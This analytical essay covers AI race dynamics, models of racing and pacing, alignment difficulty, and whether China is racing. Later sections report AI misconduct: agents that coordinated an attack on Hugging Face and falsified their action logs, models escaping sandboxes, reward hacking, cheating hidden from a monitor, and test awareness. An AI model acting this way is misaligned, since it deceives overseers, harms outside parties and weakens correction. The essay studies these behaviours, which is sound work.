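When states are unequal, they can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, which the three simple games leave out. A state far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning an even contest prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because racing adds danger and hardly improves its chances. The state behind still races unless catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good, since cutting corners is its only real hope of winning.

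The word "moratorium" in the paper's title is misleading. In this model, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. A state that pauses alone against an equal rival still wins 18% of the time. The result therefore supports slower, completely safe development. Modeling an agreement never to build superintelligence would require another payoff, for the world as it is now.

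### Racing and pacing over many years

States and companies can also change speed during the race in response to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the maximum. There is no risk of disaster while safety knowledge can handle the more capable company's AI. Once that AI moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both companies face a risk of a disaster that ends all their profits, and the risk may grow as the AI gets further ahead. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

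The outcome depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever would be worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which changes over time.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

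The first cutoff is the growth in profit that both companies give up by advancing together at the pace of safety. If the hazard is below that, slowing down isn't worthwhile even when the other company does the same. The second cutoff is higher because a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing also loses ground. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but the race continues because a leader whose rival will race regardless does slightly better by racing, earning 0.345 per unit of its starting profit, than by slowing until the rival catches up, which earns 0.340.

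In the middle range, companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone speeds up. Faster safety progress and more patience both make pacing easier to sustain. The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so any concern for the rest of the world would also help. But safety knowledge in the model grows at the same rate whatever they do, while in reality safety research may depend on having advanced AI models to study.

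Gan measures the same conflict by how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. One of three racing companies would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Half a point of the difference arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 points come from the wish to arrive first. As a result, the companies pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

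The 7.5 points come from an assumption about how fast the companies race, not from a measurement. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that speed. The two forces also multiply each other. In the model, removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each company bear the full danger of its own research lowers it to 33%.

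A prisoner's dilemma can also exist without a prize for coming first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling, while limited human time and attention keep up the cost of checking the result. As the gap grows, each firm gains by deploying AI whose work nobody has checked, while much of the risk falls on others. Suppose skipping the checks saves a firm 2 units and does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over ten firms including itself. Each firm gains 1 by skipping, so all ten skip and each ends up 8 worse off. Slower rivals would not remove this incentive. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such harm, and public investment in verification.

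### The Manhattan Trap

Many arguments for racing concern states and assume that the prize is overwhelming. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use that assumption to argue against racing. They grant supporters of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. They argue that a state would still have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning.

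The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project this large is hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no lead to use for safety. Espionage adds to the danger, because a rival can keep pace by stealing the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

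The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped them. Katzke and Futerman also think the premise makes such an escape more likely. Slow progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger, described earlier, is that whoever controls the system could seize power inside the winning democracy.

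They conclude that states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

The conclusion is weaker if control is likely but not certain, as an example in the paper shows. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, and a state concerned only with survival regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% chance, so the United States builds. Racing is dangerous in this case but not self-defeating. The United States would hold back only if it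 were at least 90% sure that China would not build, which requires far more trust than one chance in nine.

The other two dangers can lower that requirement. If a controlled project also carried a 15% risk of a ruinous war and then a 15% risk of a seizure of power at home, the total danger would be about 35%, and 65% confidence in China would be enough. The argument therefore holds only if all three dangers are present or one is very large. It also holds only if states want nothing more than to survive. Suppose a state valued supremacy more than about 11% above the present, on a scale where extinction is 0. It would take the 90% gamble even if it knew its rival would never build, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

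The argument is still a good reply to anyone who claims that superintelligence would bring total dominance but expects rivals to let someone build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a related case with a weaker premise about war. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but reply that unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states might each believe they would win a war. The belief that being first is decisive could be enough to cause a war, whether or not it is true.

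### How people behave in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play a game of this kind. They built on earlier models, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which players choose between safe and unsafe development each round. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other company.

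In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won a prize worth £2, or the two shared it if they were level. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

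The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time, a small to moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

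The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure fell to about 1.3 after a player's own safe move and was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

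The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players in front were more likely to choose unsafe development again. Simpler versions of the analysis that don't separate these cases also link being in front to unsafe choices, but only weakly. The title's finding fits the subversion case, in which the state behind takes the risks, but it needs a new experiment to test it.

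The game also differs from the race that people in the caution frame fear, because a setback hurt only the winner, while the loser kept all earnings from the rounds. Every player had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show what less competition would do. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed almost nothing, which gives some reason to doubt that greater danger alone will make people careful.

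AI systems are so far a poor substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to their opponents and to their place in the race. Some could repeat the rules but lost track of the score, and rewording the task without changing the game could alter how models played.

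### Which results survive a change of assumptions

In every model that varies the winner's advantage, a bigger advantage makes racing more attractive. The models represent this advantage as enmity, the gap between a safe win and a safe loss, or the strength of a commercial contest. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

More competitors also tend to increase the danger. In the Armstrong model with μ = 2, full enmity and no information, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five. In Gan's main scenario, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If each additional company adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, companies may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

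The change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt is less secure, because it depends on careful development reducing the risk. In the tables at the start, careful development removes all the risk. If it removed none, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 100%, just as slowing alone is pointless when extra time doesn't reduce the risk.

Requiring more safety work doesn't necessarily slow a race either. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that each company must spend on safety rises from 5% to 25%, the companies move computing power from serving customers to capability research, which grows from 50% to 75% of the total. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

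Whether information about rivals makes a race safer depends on the model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single choice, and knowing the gap between teams can make the race more dangerous because a team can work out how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they learn. A company that can hide new AI systems for long enough can break an agreement and build a lasting lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of danger, companies keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short. As one remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators follow a company's internal progress. Gan finds that if companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish would also reach foreign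 rivals.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how far ahead a rival is can tempt a state to cut corners, while knowing whether the rival has kept its word lets the state hold back without being cheated. Katzke and Futerman write that ideal verification would reveal only whether a state is complying, but that real inspections tend to expose other secrets too, which has made arms control rare.

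## How hard is alignment, and what would more time buy?

The difficulty of alignment is the first crux because it determines whether winning the race is worth anything. If alignment is hard, a reckless winner loses along with everyone else, whereas if it is easy, the main question left is who should lead. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky observed that people who expect alignment to be very hard heavily favour caution, while those who expect it to be easy, or who find the idea of misaligned AI silly, are often more interested in competition.

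Strategy doesn't depend only on how hard alignment is. Adversarial technological maturity would be dangerous even if alignment were easy, and hard alignment is a reason to slow down only if delay reduces the risk. So someone who thinks alignment is hard also needs a view about what researchers would do with extra time.

### What experts expect

Karnofsky illustrated the disagreement with an informal 2021 survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Its two questions covered the risk to humanity's future from doing too little technical safety research and the risk from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents gave similar answers to both. Some saw less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, some saw more than 95%, and the rest were scattered in between.

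Later surveys are larger, but they measure something else. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and could revise their answers (the Delphi method). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no further precautions, the panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 16.6% chance that competition would cause one by pushing developers or states to release unsafe systems. Assuming practical precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%, but the estimate for competition did not.

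The panel's answers show that concern is widespread, but they are a poor measure of how hard alignment is. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm by criminals and by accident as well as harm by misaligned systems, and a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at only about 3%. Because the panel's results are averages, we can't tell how much individual experts disagreed, or whether they were still as divided as in 2021. The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026, which gave both camps much more evidence to argue about.

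### The case that alignment is tractable

Optimists point out that language models pick up concepts such as honesty, harm and permission from the enormous amount of human writing they train on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which such models reproduced some patterns of human judgement. A developer can therefore train a model to act on ideas it has already learned, rather than having to define good behaviour from scratch.

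*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blogger's summary of the research, describes models that learned to cheat on tasks during training and then began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and pretending to be aligned. The researchers reduced this effect by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. Optimists can point out that a serious fault had a simple fix, but the spread of misbehaviour surprised the researchers, and developers can fix only the faults they notice.

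Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues more formally that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" in the models it assessed. It relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on any one kind of evidence. It reaches the stronger conclusion by combining all four, so that conclusion depends on their not all being wrong for the same reason. If models recognised tests and behaved well in them, both the tests and much of the experience with earlier models would be weaker evidence.

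Anthropic lists that possibility among the limits of its argument. It also acknowledges that as models grow larger, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly.

### Why good test results may mislead

Pessimists see these limits as the main problem, because all the evidence comes from systems that people can still correct and shut down. Such systems give little indication of what one strong enough to resist its developers would do, and a mistake with that stronger system might be irreversible. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also cautious about current systems, writing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "alignment is not solved" and that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

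Training can also hide a fault without removing it. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added the monitor's output to the reward and trained heavily on it, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention. A developer who relied only on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

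Models already often recognize tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and when AISI tested an earlier version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to measure something narrower, the share of test transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

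A model may not always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. A model that treats everything as an exercise may attack a target it would have left alone if it had recognised that the target was real.

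Both camps can claim support from another of Anthropic's tests. The company put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also became better at finding software flaws.

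To an optimist, a 92% fall in a dangerous habit while the model grew more capable looks like successful alignment work. A pessimist replies that Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the sandbox as a test. Opus 5.5 did almost as well even though awareness of tests shaped its choices less often, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. But this is only a partial check, because the two measurements come from different sets of tests, and awareness of a test still shaped a choice by Opus 5.5 in more than a third of the transcripts.

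### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on exercises in exploiting software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It then let three outside investigators spend six days at the company: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

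About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the test, and they began looking for another way to pass. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

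The attack seems to have been unnecessary even for cheating, because within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required. They held back from using them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, but METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents "only rarely" seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put a lot of work into ways of falsifying the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output, but these were all small trials that were easy to notice.

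An optimist can point out that the conditions were unusual and that the agents' written reasoning was clear enough for outsiders to work out their motives. Most of the activity came from one internal model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model Greenblatt names, accounted for about 5% of it. The difference suggests that this behaviour depends partly on how developers train a model, so better training might reduce it.

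Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, draws a much darker conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" and argues that an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

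The investigation may understate the problem. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says it removed nothing else important without saying so. The investigation also covered only a short period, while OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day but had still not disclosed everything.

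How rare such behaviour is depends on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found no case as severe as the four it had already identified, a rate of fewer than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the model did have that chance. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

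Anthropic's search also shows how easily a developer can miss an incident. The company's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only after it noticed a missing set of transcripts while preparing records for METR. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

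### How often models cheat

Cheating on ordinary tasks is common enough to measure more precisely. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a good score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

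The table combines rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
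| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

AISI had found a narrower range of cheating rates in July, when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. The models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked. AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive, and thought its frequency depended largely on training methods, not just on a model's abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

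The most encouraging Gray Swan result for optimists is that some of the most capable models cheat the least. If misalignment grew automatically with capability, the most capable models should cheat the most. The differences between models also suggest that developers have methods that work, even if some use them poorly or not at all.

Pessimists focus on the cheating that remains. At a rate of 0.8%, models would still cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about alignment, notes that models sometimes cite an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning and cheat anyway. *Your AIs don't do what you want* presents more than three thousand examples from ordinary use, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because people still give these models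 small jobs. Cawley (2026) expresses the same worry in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

The two readings are compatible, because a developer can make cheating much rarer without making a model safe enough for work in which one failure would be a disaster. The figures also matter for the competition frame, because if the most careless developer's model cheats almost 80 times as often as the most careful one's, it matters which of them leads. But a developer's country does not show how careful it is. InternetUA reports that open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, alongside those of the American company Nvidia, and the two models with even higher rates came from American companies.

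### How cheating spreads in groups

A model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

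In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated once they could see a teammate's cheat in a shared record that marked it as accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

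The same experiments contain some hopeful results. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but after two warnings only 2 did. The wording of the instructions mattered too. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Team agents who had an empty record and were not told this cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. Much of the problem therefore came from how the experimenter had arranged the work, which people can change without solving alignment in general.

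The 94% figure doesn't predict what agents will do elsewhere, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and relied on a single OpenAI model for many of the main results. Opus 5.5's good record may be just as specific to these experiments, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

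Cheating can also start and spread without an experimenter's help. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others objected and reported it, also unprompted. Anthropic acknowledges in *Frontier Red Team* that very little is known about how agents behave in groups. This weakens the optimists' case in particular, because most of the reassuring figures come from models that worked alone.

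### What people would do with more time

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the same incidents. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the idea "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that worry researchers, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, and he has a three-step plan for obtaining that time.

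One objection to this argument is that safety research needs frontier models. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about those of 2026 by studying them, then the models of 2026 may also be too weak to shed much light on systems that could escape control. Delaying stronger models would then also delay the research that depends on them. This is a strong objection to a long halt at a low level of capability, and it was a good reason to doubt a pause in 2023.

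Slowing down now would give researchers time to work through a backlog of faults that they can already observe but can't reliably fix, while the current models remain available. It would do little about faults that appear only at higher capability, and developers would need to slow down again when those appeared. This favours shorter delays at each new level of capability over one long delay, in line with Bostrom's case for a late pause.

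Others object that companies would waste the time. A company that slows the growth of its models' abilities might move its staff to selling products, or might train its models to pass existing safety tests without learning how they behave elsewhere. Alignment is still unsolved more than three years after the 2023 call for a pause. But models improved rapidly in those years, and developers were already building the next generation while researchers studied the current one. Time alone was therefore not enough, but we still don't know what researchers could achieve if models changed more slowly.

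A few small pauses in 2026 give some indication of what more time could achieve. AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations in August, after Mythos 5 acted against real people in its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened the controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations. The pause of about two months clearly improved security, though it made no model better aligned.

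*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic halted its riskiest reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because of what the training data was teaching its models. The company used the pause to examine the training itself, which is closer to what Amodei has in mind because it deals with a possible cause of misalignment.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that access matters as well as time. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It then invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The investigators also used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Without this kind of openness, outside researchers would have little to study during a slowdown.

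### Whether safety research is keeping up

The best current evidence on how safety research compares with capability is a judgement by AISI. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that capability progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", especially now that risks emerge while a system is still in development. This supports Amodei's view that safety work is falling behind, but it doesn't show how quickly safety work would catch up if developers slowed down.

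Researchers have no agreed measure of how fast alignment is progressing. They can track capability by giving successive models harder tasks, but a falling rate of misbehaviour is more ambiguous. It could mean that a model is better aligned, that it recognises more often that it is being tested, or that its developer has trained away only the fault the test measures.

The uncertainty is large enough to change the strategy, because the best delay in Bostrom's model depends heavily on how fast safety work removes risk. Sandbox violations fell 92% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but nobody has shown that total risk fell in the same proportion. If it had, that would suggest a very fast rate and a delay of less than two years, about as long as the one Amodei wants. The sandbox test measures one known behavior, whereas much of the danger comes from faults that researchers have not yet found.

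A better test would be whether a method that stops cheating in one generation of models also works in the next, including when models work in teams and in situations they don't identify as tests. If it does, time spent on today's models reduces the danger from later ones. If each generation needs a new method, developers will have to find it after the model exists and before they give the model enough freedom to do serious harm.

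## What would a rival do with the lead?

A country that slows down to work on alignment may lose its lead, so it needs some idea of what its rival would do with that lead. In the simple model, this depends on how likely the rival's AI is to be misaligned (m_r) and how good an aligned future under the rival would be (v). The rival's aims also matter, because a country that wants something else from AI is less likely to take the lead.

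Most of this debate takes an American perspective, with China as the rival. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, writes that people in the AI industry often tell him they are not experts on China and then defend American strategy with claims about what China will do. He asked a dozen people who do study China, and they disagreed.

### Is China racing towards the same goal?

The Chinese government's biggest AI policy of recent years, the "AI+" initiative, promotes the use of AI. Officials want more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, as Lee (2026) explains in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* A country could meet those targets with models well behind the best in the world. The current five-year plan also promises to transform production by extending AI+.

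Yang Jianlei (2026), who quotes the plan in the party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, calls AI a new "production tool" in the Marxist sense and says that people don't really want to create a separate kind of mind. Yang sees global competition shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where China can draw on plentiful electricity and a complete industrial base. But Yang also complains that China has grown used to following others' breakthroughs, and considers the move from following to leading an urgent problem.

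Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Americans tend to judge each new result by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Despite this difference, Sheehan says AI is "far and away the technology they care the most about" in Beijing.

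Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, but he considers himself an outlier for taking such statements seriously. Thompson also cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investors' meeting as evidence that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

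jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. At least one has gone further in public. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Earlier that year, Alibaba had announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

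Spending is weak evidence about aims, though. The same data centres can train a more capable model or run an existing one for factories and shops. American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so China's shortage of computing power isn't necessarily a sign of little interest in AGI.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, has an explanation that fits both the plans and the companies. Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Each expectation suits its country's strengths, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips, while the United States is strong in chips but weaker in manufacturing. Qian warns that this leaves both sides poorly placed to recognise what the other is building.

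On this evidence, several leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state is mainly pursuing adoption. The official plans don't amount to a national project to be the first to build superintelligence, which weakens the claim that China would race regardless of what the United States did. Chorzempa describes the Chinese companies as fast followers, and a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, because followers have less to copy when the leader slows down.

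This is only partly reassuring. A fast follower could end up in the lead if the leader stopped for long enough, even if nobody in the follower's government had planned it. The government could also change its mind. Sheehan says China's leaders assess new evidence without assuming that AGI is near, so strong enough evidence might convince them that it is. Yang lists the state's ability to concentrate resources on a few key fields as one of China's advantages.

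A country may also refuse to slow down even if it isn't racing for superintelligence. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner, but adds that Beijing doesn't intend to hold back its own progress just because Americans fear losing control of theirs. Individual researchers feel the pressure too. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to equal him at his speciality within a year. Liu writes that other companies' models would advance even if he sabotaged his employer's, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

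### Would a Chinese leader be careful?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's case against a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also makes it hard to draw such a sharp contrast with American companies.

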